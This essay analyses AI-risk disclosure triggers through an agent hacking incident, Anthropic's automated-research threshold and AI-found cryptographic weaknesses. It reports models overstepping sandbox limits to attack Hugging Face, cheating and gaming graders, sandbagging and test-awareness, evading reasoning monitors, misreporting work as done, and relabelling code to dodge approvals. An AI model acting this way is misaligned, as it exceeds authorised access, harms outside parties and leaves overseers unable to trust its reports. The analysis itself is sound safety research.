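Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public notice of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't know which model was behind it or who was operating it. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave in August to show that OpenAI had not yet connected its own agents with the attack either. Four days after the notice, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the break-in.

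| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's security responders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not the source |
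| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models as the cause | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | The public |

OpenAI told the public within a day of learning what had happened, but the delay came earlier, when staff saw the warning signs and did not treat them as serious. OpenAI staff first saw the message board about ten weeks before it was described publicly. These facts don't settle whether the laws in force required an earlier report. State authorities were still seeking information in late August, when Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

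The early public account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions, and described the main one as a "pre-release model". A week later it said this was a research prototype never intended for release. Wijk and colleagues then found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference matters for judging the risk, because agents that study how to deceive a grader are a bigger problem for oversight than agents that copy answers. The short first notice was still useful, but a disclosure rule should also require the developer to update it.

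The outside investigation was limited to six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The three investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

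Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Had any test signalled it?

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cited in its July statement, had already shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex, multi-step cyber operations. A cyber trigger could reasonably have fired on that evidence. The resulting disclosure would have warned hospitals and software companies about attackers who might use such a model, but it would not have warned Hugging Face that a model in a developer's own test might attack it without being told to.

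METR came closest to predicting that. In its *Progress Report*, METR summarized evidence from the four companies that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. The Decoder notes that the underlying study had documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies. METR also expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. OpenAI's agents behaved much as this would suggest, but METR was assessing the industry and set no threshold that could have obliged a particular company to act.

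METR published a more specific warning on 26 June, in its finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, OpenAI gave copies of that model a test with many impossible tasks. But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest ran on the research model, which METR's finding did not cover.

The best evidence was in OpenAI's own incident records. Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A duty to report every such breach to a regulator would have applied then. Given how many minor cases METR found, that duty would also produce many minor reports, so confidential notices would suit it better than public ones. After the incident, METR urged companies to log these cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies'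 own investigations. Neither a broad benchmark nor a threat-model evaluation can replace such a log, because a task score omits most of what an agent did during the task.

In ExploitGym itself, for example, agents worked out within hours of setting up the board how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks without exploiting anything. They hesitated to use this method only because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. If they had submitted those answers, OpenAI might have recorded a very high score for exploitation that never happened.

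### Capability and propensity

Most tests that companies use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold measure capability, which is what the model can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation, including things nobody asked for. When a model helps a terrorist, capability matters most because the terrorist supplies the intention. Both matter for replication and other harms that a model might cause by itself. A capable model may be safe to run in large numbers if it never oversteps its task. A weak model that constantly oversteps may do little damage, but a more capable successor could do more if it has the same tendency.

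Training can create such habits. According to Sabin, OpenAI's technical report contains evidence that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for it. One agent, assigned to recreate a program, broke into the original, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task.

After the incident, OpenAI built a propensity test in which evaluators give a model a difficult or impossible task and record whether it goes beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

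That is a large improvement, but a measured rate of zero is less reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents. If a model oversteps in none of n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials that is 1%, or 200 agents in a run of 20,000. A few agents can also draw in many others, as happened in July, and testing one agent at a time cannot measure that.

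A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, found its own tests less informative as a result. The new OpenAI test might be particularly easy to recognise because it resembles an incident that journalists had covered for weeks.

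### Low scores from able models

Propensity also affects capability scores, because a model that can do a task may not do its best. For example, it might hold back if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities and expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacked the ability or held back.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 coding problems when evaluators present them as ordinary work, but only 20 when they present the same problems as a safety test. The model's ability hasn't changed, so an evaluator who saw only the second score would underestimate it. Rule-out evaluations are especially vulnerable to this problem because evaluators take failure as evidence that the model lacks a capability, and a model can also fail on purpose.

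The obvious check, monitoring the model's written reasoning, may not be reliable. In September OpenAI reported that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors when evaluators told them to try, though it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

Giving the model the same problems under both descriptions is a better check. A gap between the scores suggests that the lower one understates the model's ability. If the scores agree, the model may be doing its best both times or holding back both times. Some tasks also look dangerous however an evaluator describes them.

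Scoring rules can also understate a model's capability, even when the model isn't reluctant. METR's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 11.3-hour horizon, counts every cheating attempt as a failure, even on tasks the model might have completed honestly. It is therefore a cautious estimate of what Sol did within the rules and could be well below what it was able to do.

Broad benchmarks have weaknesses as triggers, but they can help detect when a model is deliberately underperforming on a replication test. A model has less reason to hold back on an ordinary programming test than on an obvious test of its ability to escape. If a model sets records in programming but fails simple tasks in a replication test, its developer should have to explain the difference before relying on the failure as evidence of safety.

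## Automated AI research: Anthropic's acceleration test

A broad score is only indirect evidence about biological weapons, cyberattack or autonomous replication, because each of these depends on particular skills. The fear about automated AI research is that models in general will improve too fast, and a broad score is much closer to a measure of that. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used a composite index as one of its tests for this threat.

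### The feedback loop

Companies already use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results while they develop the next model. If the next model is better at this work, the one after it arrives sooner. Progress can still slow down, because easy improvements run out and researchers have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. The fear is that each new model will speed up research by more than these obstacles slow it down, so that progress keeps accelerating.

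*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a Georgetown University workshop report, describes AI systems as integral to the research pipeline at leading companies and notes that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. Senior people in the industry are also concerned about this prospect. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter on the subject when it came out on 28 July. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

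*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's long commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quotes the report as suggesting that the "effective scaleup" within a year could, in the extreme case, be between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. Effective scale-up is the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which each of these triples in a year, for a ninefold scale-up. At that pace, a thousandfold scale-up would take about three years and a ten-billionfold one more than ten. In the extreme case, dangerous biological and cyber abilities that would otherwise have arrived over those years could all arrive within a single year.

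### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy names several fields in which automated research could be dangerous, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and progress to be easiest to assess. A model crosses the threshold if either of these conditions holds:

1. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
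2. The pace of AI progress has at least doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that if the trend continues, it will probably accelerate further.

The second condition compares progress with both the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. A doubling means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, the yearly scale-up would rise from ninefold to 81-fold (9 × 9).

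Anthropic has found this condition hard to word. The February 2026 version described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, which is harder to achieve.

A further revision in July addressed the case where AI contributes a great deal but the overall pace of progress stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's index used to rise by ten points a year. As easy ideas run out, it would now rise by only five without AI, but AI assistance brings the rise back to ten. AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, yet the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that AI's contribution and the shortage of easy ideas may continue to cancel each other out.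 That makes sense if the threshold is meant to catch only a runaway loop, but it also means the company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

### Three rules for publication, and who applies them

The policy contains three separate duties to publish, and only one of them depends on general ability:

| What sets off publication | What it rests on | Models covered |
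|---|---|---|
| Three to six months since the last Risk Report | The calendar | All released models, and internal ones whose risks significantly exceed those in an earlier Risk Report |
| Release of a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed in public | General ability | Released models |
| A finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public, with 30 days to publish | Risks from misalignment or automated research | Internal models |

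A large gain in general ability is therefore enough to require an analysis when Anthropic releases a model, but not while the company keeps it in-house.

The company decides in every case. Its experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive must approve it, as must the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers.

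Crossing the threshold for automated research can also trigger an external review. Anthropic must obtain one if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. If Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, this requirement does not apply, but the Trust can still ask for a review.

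### Research tasks that no longer ruled anything out

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks as rule-out evaluations for earlier models, because a model that failed them probably could not speed up AI research by much. It had matched scores on the tasks to the hours a skilled person would need to reach them. On one task, making a piece of numerical code run 300 times as fast counted as 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview made it run 399 times as fast. Three tasks had a 40-hour mark, and Mythos Preview passed it on two. The third was writing a compiler, where the model passed 77% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

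The scores had other problems. Mythos Preview cheated in two new ways. On a task about speeding up the training of a small language model, it moved the slow part of a calculation outside the section being timed. On another, it trained a forecasting model on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded those runs. It later discovered that results on the language-model task also depended on which processor each run happened to get. When it held the hardware constant, Claude Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from 35-fold to 51-fold. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached 33-fold, apparently because it usually stopped after one round of improvements (Anthropic). Opus 4.7 would therefore have crossed a 40-fold trigger only after the hardware correction, and Opus 4.8 would not have crossed it with the correction in place.

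Without the tasks, Anthropic relied mainly on what staff saw in their daily work. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but didn't hold one.

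The published examples of failure help explain the judgement. While writing a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors, some of which remained after the user's requests to check the text. When asked to make some code faster, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. A new scientist might make factual errors like these, but a colleague would quickly notice the repeated runs.

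An outside tester found Mythos Preview more capable than these examples suggest. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. The problem was unusually well suited to AI because it was self-contained and the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

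### Fitting two straight lines

Anthropic's other evidence came from its own version of the Epoch index, which it calls the AECI. It applies Epoch's calculation to scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots its record-setting models against time, picks one as a breakpoint, and fits separate straight lines to the earlier and later periods. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

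An invented example shows how much the breakpoint matters. Suppose models A to E each set a record, with scores of 100, 110, 115, 120 and 132 at 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years. The first four scores lie on a line that rises ten points a year, and E is seven points above it. The table gives the ratio for each possible breakpoint, using a least-squares line fitted to the scores on each side, with the breakpoint model included in both fits.

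| Breakpoint (invented data) | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 10 | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| Model C | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Model D | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |

The same five scores show a doubling if the break comes at D, but not at B or C. An early breakpoint mixes the jump with years of ordinary progress, while a late one isolates the jump but depends on very few models. For example, if E had scored 129, the ratio at D would fall from 2.4 to 1.8.

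Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Whether a rule requiring disclosure at a ratio of 2 applied would have depended on which breakpoint Anthropic used. The score was also uncertain. When Anthropic reported the index again in June, Mythos Preview's highest score was 158.91, with a 95% interval of 156.19 to 162.84. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a model precisely, and Anthropic said that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the model's score.

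Anthropic ran two useful checks. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how far the ratio moved, and it repeated the whole calculation for each past release using only the data available at the time. The second check matters for a disclosure rule because it shows whether the test would have flagged every ordinary release. Anyone adopting the method as a trigger should publish its results in full.

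### What the slope can rule out

Anthropic calls the index a rule-out measure, arguing that AI cannot be causing a dramatic acceleration if the overall pace has not risen. That holds for the threshold in the July revision, which requires the overall pace to double. A flat trend can therefore rule out a runaway loop up to the time of measurement, but it can't show how much of the research AI is doing, because AI may be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

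A rising slope is even less conclusive because it can have many causes, such as hiring more people, buying more computing power or having a good idea. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the index on the forum LessWrong, suspects that model size explains much of the jump, since a company that trains a much larger model than before may get a one-off gain. The commenter also notes that Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, stayed on the old trend. This suggests a jump in one line of models rather than faster research across the company.

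Another limitation is that the test detects acceleration late. A model's score reflects the research that went into building it, which staff did with the help of older models, so Mythos Preview's own contribution can show up only in its successors' scores. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as calling the doubling a "potential early warning", but measuring a new slope takes several new models, and the loop would be speeding up while the company waited for them.

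### Four reasons for discounting the jump

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview and gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic's most direct argument was that people had made the advances behind the jump. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. If true, this nearly settles the matter, but researchers may be poor judges of how much a tool contributed to their own best ideas. Anthropic could not publish the details because they would reveal its methods. It gave outside reviewers more information, but its account of their work describes how well the model did research and doesn't report whether any of them agreed about the cause of the jump. A reviewer who saw the evidence could have published a one-sentence verdict without revealing any secrets.

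Anthropic also argued that the slope measures past progress, so any acceleration caused by AI would be due to earlier models, not Mythos Preview. This is correct but not reassuring. If earlier, weaker models had already doubled the pace of progress, the loop would have begun sooner than the company thought, and a better model would presumably strengthen it. The argument shows that the index cannot assess the newest model, but it gives no reason to think that the threshold has not been crossed.

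The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI at all, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power, so that progress speeds up by much less than productivity does. A simple formula makes the argument concrete:

speed-up in progress = u^ε

Here u is the gain in researchers' productivity, and ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly progress responds to it. Anthropic did not give its value for ε, but it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it saw. Solving 40^ε = 2 gives ε ≈ 0.19. On these figures, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 30% (4^0.19 ≈ 1.3). If ε were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace. The result depends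 heavily on ε, which outsiders can't check, and on staff estimates that varied widely.

A 30% speed-up would be worth knowing about, but the policy imposes no duty at that level. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. A duty to notify would suit such a threshold well.

Finally, early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview proved less significant when Anthropic examined them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than discovered something independently. This is helpful evidence that enthusiasm can inflate first impressions. But Anthropic acknowledged that it followed up only on claims that the model had achieved something important, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

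The evidence that the model can't replace researchers is fairly convincing, since it failed often enough for staff to collect and publish examples. The evidence on acceleration is weaker, because the best of it is private and another part relies on an unpublished estimate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

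### Mythos 5 and the case against compounding

In June, Claude Mythos 5 set the next record on the index, scoring 161.29 with an interval of 157.32 to 165.39. It was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, as if the line had moved up once and then continued at its old slope. Anthropic argued that a feedback loop would have pushed Mythos 5 further above the trend than Mythos Preview.

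This is some evidence against a loop, but the two models' intervals overlap across most of their range, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate acceleration. Mythos Preview also had little time to affect the result, since staff began using it on 24 February, 15 weeks before Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card. As with biological uplift, the conclusion depends on the baseline. Both models stand out from the trend before Mythos Preview, but the difference between them looks like ordinary progress.

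Anthropic again gave more weight to staff experience, and this time it counted the model's failures. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 and reported unfinished or unchecked work as done in 16. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, it tried to label its own code as a person's work, which would have reduced the approvals needed from two to one. Such failures are good evidence that the model could not run a research department unsupervised, but weaker evidence about whether it was speeding up the people who supervised it.

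The company also measured that speed-up internally. It said the measures fell well short of a doubling, but published only some of them, citing competition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share is easy to count but will soon stop being informative, because it can't go much higher. It also measures the writing of code, which seldom limits research.

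Despite its finding, Anthropic restricted Fable 5, the public version of the model. Fable 5's filters pass cybersecurity requests to an older model, and they normally do the same with requests to help develop advanced language models, such as designing systems for large training runs. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up developers with weaker safeguards.

### A model that stays inside the company

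On 14 August Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which disclosed a stronger model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low.

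Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the broad AECI index, a lead he takes to be about a month's progress. But on CoBench, a test built from problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 correctly diagnosed the cause of 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 would probably not have set off a trigger based on the AECI, although it was clearly better at a task that matters for automated research.

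Unlike the index, CoBench ranks Mythos Preview above Mythos 5, even though Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Either Mythos 5 was slightly worse at this kind of work or the difference is noise. CoBench tests finding the cause of a known problem, which is easier than deciding which problem to work on. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, because it is built from the company's internal records.

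The rule based on general ability could never have led to disclosure of Model 2, because Anthropic does not plan to release it. The 30-day rule might not have applied either, since it compares a model with every other model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. Those include Mythos 5, and Model 2 was only somewhat stronger than Mythos 5. The scheduled Risk Report uses an older baseline, the previous report. That was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, which covered nothing more capable than Opus 4.6, and Model 2 was far more capable. The reporting schedule was probably the most reliable of the three triggers in this case. It was also slow, because the report described the company as of 15 July. If staff were using Model 2 by then, the public learned of it at least 30 days later.

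Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low and said the model was well below the level of its human researchers and engineers (Anthropic).

### Outside reviewers

The February Risk Report had concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticising the evidence, not claiming that the risk was high. It had seen non-public material, and in May it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with METR's updated review. An outside reviewer with access could therefore get the company to change its account, even though the threshold for compulsory review had not been crossed.

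METR had less evidence for its assessment of Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged, partly from a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the company. As task-based tests saturate, outside evaluators will depend more on company records, so a disclosure rule would have to give them access to those records.

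Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's models cannot yet replace its researchers. He is more skeptical that AI has as little effect on progress as the index implies, and he thinks the models' reported failures are no worse than one would expect from a junior employee. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision under it is pending. Anthropic had revised this threshold's wording in April and again in July. The April version took effect five days before the company published its finding on Mythos Preview. Anthropic described that change as a clarification, and the earlier wording may well have led to the same finding, but outsiders had no chance to discuss the new wording before the company applied it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review for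 the August report but did not.

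## Cryptography: a risk found through general mathematical ability

Anthropic's policy named automated research as a threat before the company had to judge whether a model had reached the threshold. In the autumn of 2026, the public learned that unreleased models at two companies had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It is much less clear that any developer's policy covered this threat.

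Cryptography keeps messages and payments private by requiring an eavesdropper to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. For most schemes in use, nobody has proved that the problem is as hard as it looks. People trust these schemes because experts have searched for a shortcut for years and failed. A model that is good enough at mathematics may find one, even if nobody trained it to attack anything.

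The flaws that made Claude Mythos Preview famous in the spring were mistakes in software, which a maintainer can correct with an update. A flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme remains however well programmers write the code. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) points out that breaking one scheme breaks every system built on it at once, and may also expose old messages. Replacing a scheme can take years, partly because manufacturers build it into hardware.

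### From July to December

Anthropic published the first results on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), Mythos Preview worked on HAWK largely by itself for about 60 hours, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the standards selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

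On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions or progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had set the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, with complete computer-checkable proofs for 42%. It very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. It published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders learned little about how OpenAI got the model to produce the proofs.

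Birch noticed on 22 October that the list contained no cryptography. The companies had already been talking to the US government since the summer. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that works with AI developers.

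The rest came out in eleven days. The table draws on the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) and the notices collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 25 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that AI companies are almost certainly holding back major results, and predicts that some will break systems in use |
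| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several newer schemes, and says they have no practical consequences for today's systems |
| 2 December | The NSA says that AI companies have reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and urges operators of national security systems to replace it faster |
| 2 December, late evening | Eight companies, including Apple and Microsoft, urge all organisations to do the same |
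| 3 December | British officials confirm that an undisclosed discovery exists and see no immediate threat |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they made the discoveries |

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The findings pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had "promptly" told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

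They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the models and the affected systems. Without the dates, outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were. VandeHei writes that the companies have not broken encryption in practice, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Tests without a public threshold

Both companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but their statement doesn't specify a result that would oblige them to tell anyone. It is also unclear whether a safety framework required the tests. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold in April, and OpenAI's "Critical" level concerns working exploits against well-defended systems. Finding a mathematical weakness that still takes enormous computing power to use would not meet that description, because it gives no working exploit.

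A public test for this ability did exist. In July, Fluri and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions released CryptanalysisBench. In each of its 191 tasks, a model gets the code of a real cryptographic scheme and has to write a program that breaks it. The marking software then runs the program against fresh secrets. Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes, and each of the five models tested broke between 32 and 42 of these. Fluri and colleagues knew of no practical attack on the other 142, and each model broke between six and 12 of them at full strength.

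Some of those attacks were new as far as the researchers knew. An audit of the models' work also found cases where they had rediscovered an attack by a different route, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all the successes. These results were a serious warning more than four months before the NSA's notice, and they came from a test on which scores were still well below the maximum.

The benchmark still had two gaps that mattered in the autumn. Its public-key schemes came almost entirely from NIST's post-quantum competition, so it omitted RSA and ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography, on which much of the internet relies. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company, had received a briefing and told people in December to assume that anything using either was affected. The benchmark also gives credit only for attacks that run to completion, so a model that turns an impossible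 attack into a very expensive one scores nothing. The December findings may be of that kind.

A list of threat models can miss a risk in the same way even when it includes the right heading. Evaluators who think of cyberattacks as exploiting faulty programs will collect faulty programs and count exploits. A model could improve greatly at pure mathematics without changing that count. To test for the risk, someone has to think of cryptography, choose which schemes to test, and decide whether a theoretical attack counts. Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption, that the evaluators have considered every relevant path to harm, can fail at each of these steps.

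### What a mathematics score could have warned of

The best FrontierMath score had reached 88% in June, so a trigger based on mathematics would probably have fired before most of these events. As long as the companies keep the dates secret, we can't know whether it would have fired before the first discovery, which may even have come before the October manuscripts.

A regulator would have learned nothing about cryptography from such a notice. Advances that threaten nobody would also have triggered it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and an attacker gains nothing from learning that a problem is hard.

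Mathematical progress can also strengthen confidence in a scheme. Anthropic said that three of its lattice papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, but that another lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which two of the post-quantum standards rely on. That paper gives a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

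For example, suppose the old attack on a key of n bits takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20√n). The new attack is faster only for keys longer than 400 bits, where 20√n is smaller than n. For a 100-bit key, it takes 2^200 steps, against 2^100 for the old one. A rule requiring a public warning about every attack that is faster for long enough keys would apply here, although no user of a 100-bit key is any less safe. To avoid this, the rule would have to specify the key sizes in use.

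People who followed the field closely disagreed about what the models' mathematical ability implied. On 25 November, Aaronson was virtually certain that the companies were holding back important results. Three days later, Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that they had no encryption breakthroughs to hide. The disagreement arose from scores and published proofs, and only the companies or the government could resolve it.

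### Whether to slow the research

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the story when Faisal (2026) summarised it on 4 December in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The joint statement on 5 December did not mention a pause.

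Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Reuters reported that both companies and Google had paused, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at significant findings.

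VandeHei writes that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. The companies are responsible for their own security, so the government cannot be sure how well they protect the work.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes a slowdown in discovery. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, does support close coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to prepare. But cryptography became strong through decades of open research in which experts tried to break each other's schemes. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical idea, so she expects that adversaries would keep looking if legitimate researchers stopped. Goldwasser co-founded a company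 that sells encryption products and benefits from confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

HAWK supports her side, because researchers found the weakness before anyone had to rely on the scheme. The danger of theft is harder to answer. An adversary who would need a year to find a weakness alone might get it much sooner by stealing research from a company with imperfect security. A pause would only partly help, since thieves could still take existing findings. It would mainly delay the next improvement, from a very expensive attack to an affordable one.

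The value of that delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If cryptographic ability reaches open models in four to eight months, the lag reported by the UK AI Security Institute, these two rich and well-informed companies may just finish in time, but most other organisations will not. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

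### Details for the government, a warning for the public

The government needed the details to confirm that the weaknesses were real and identify the affected systems. System owners needed to know what to replace, what to replace it with and how soon. They could act without seeing any of the mathematics, because the post-quantum standards already existed and were unaffected by the findings. This is rarely possible with software flaws, because users usually have to wait for a developer to write a fix.

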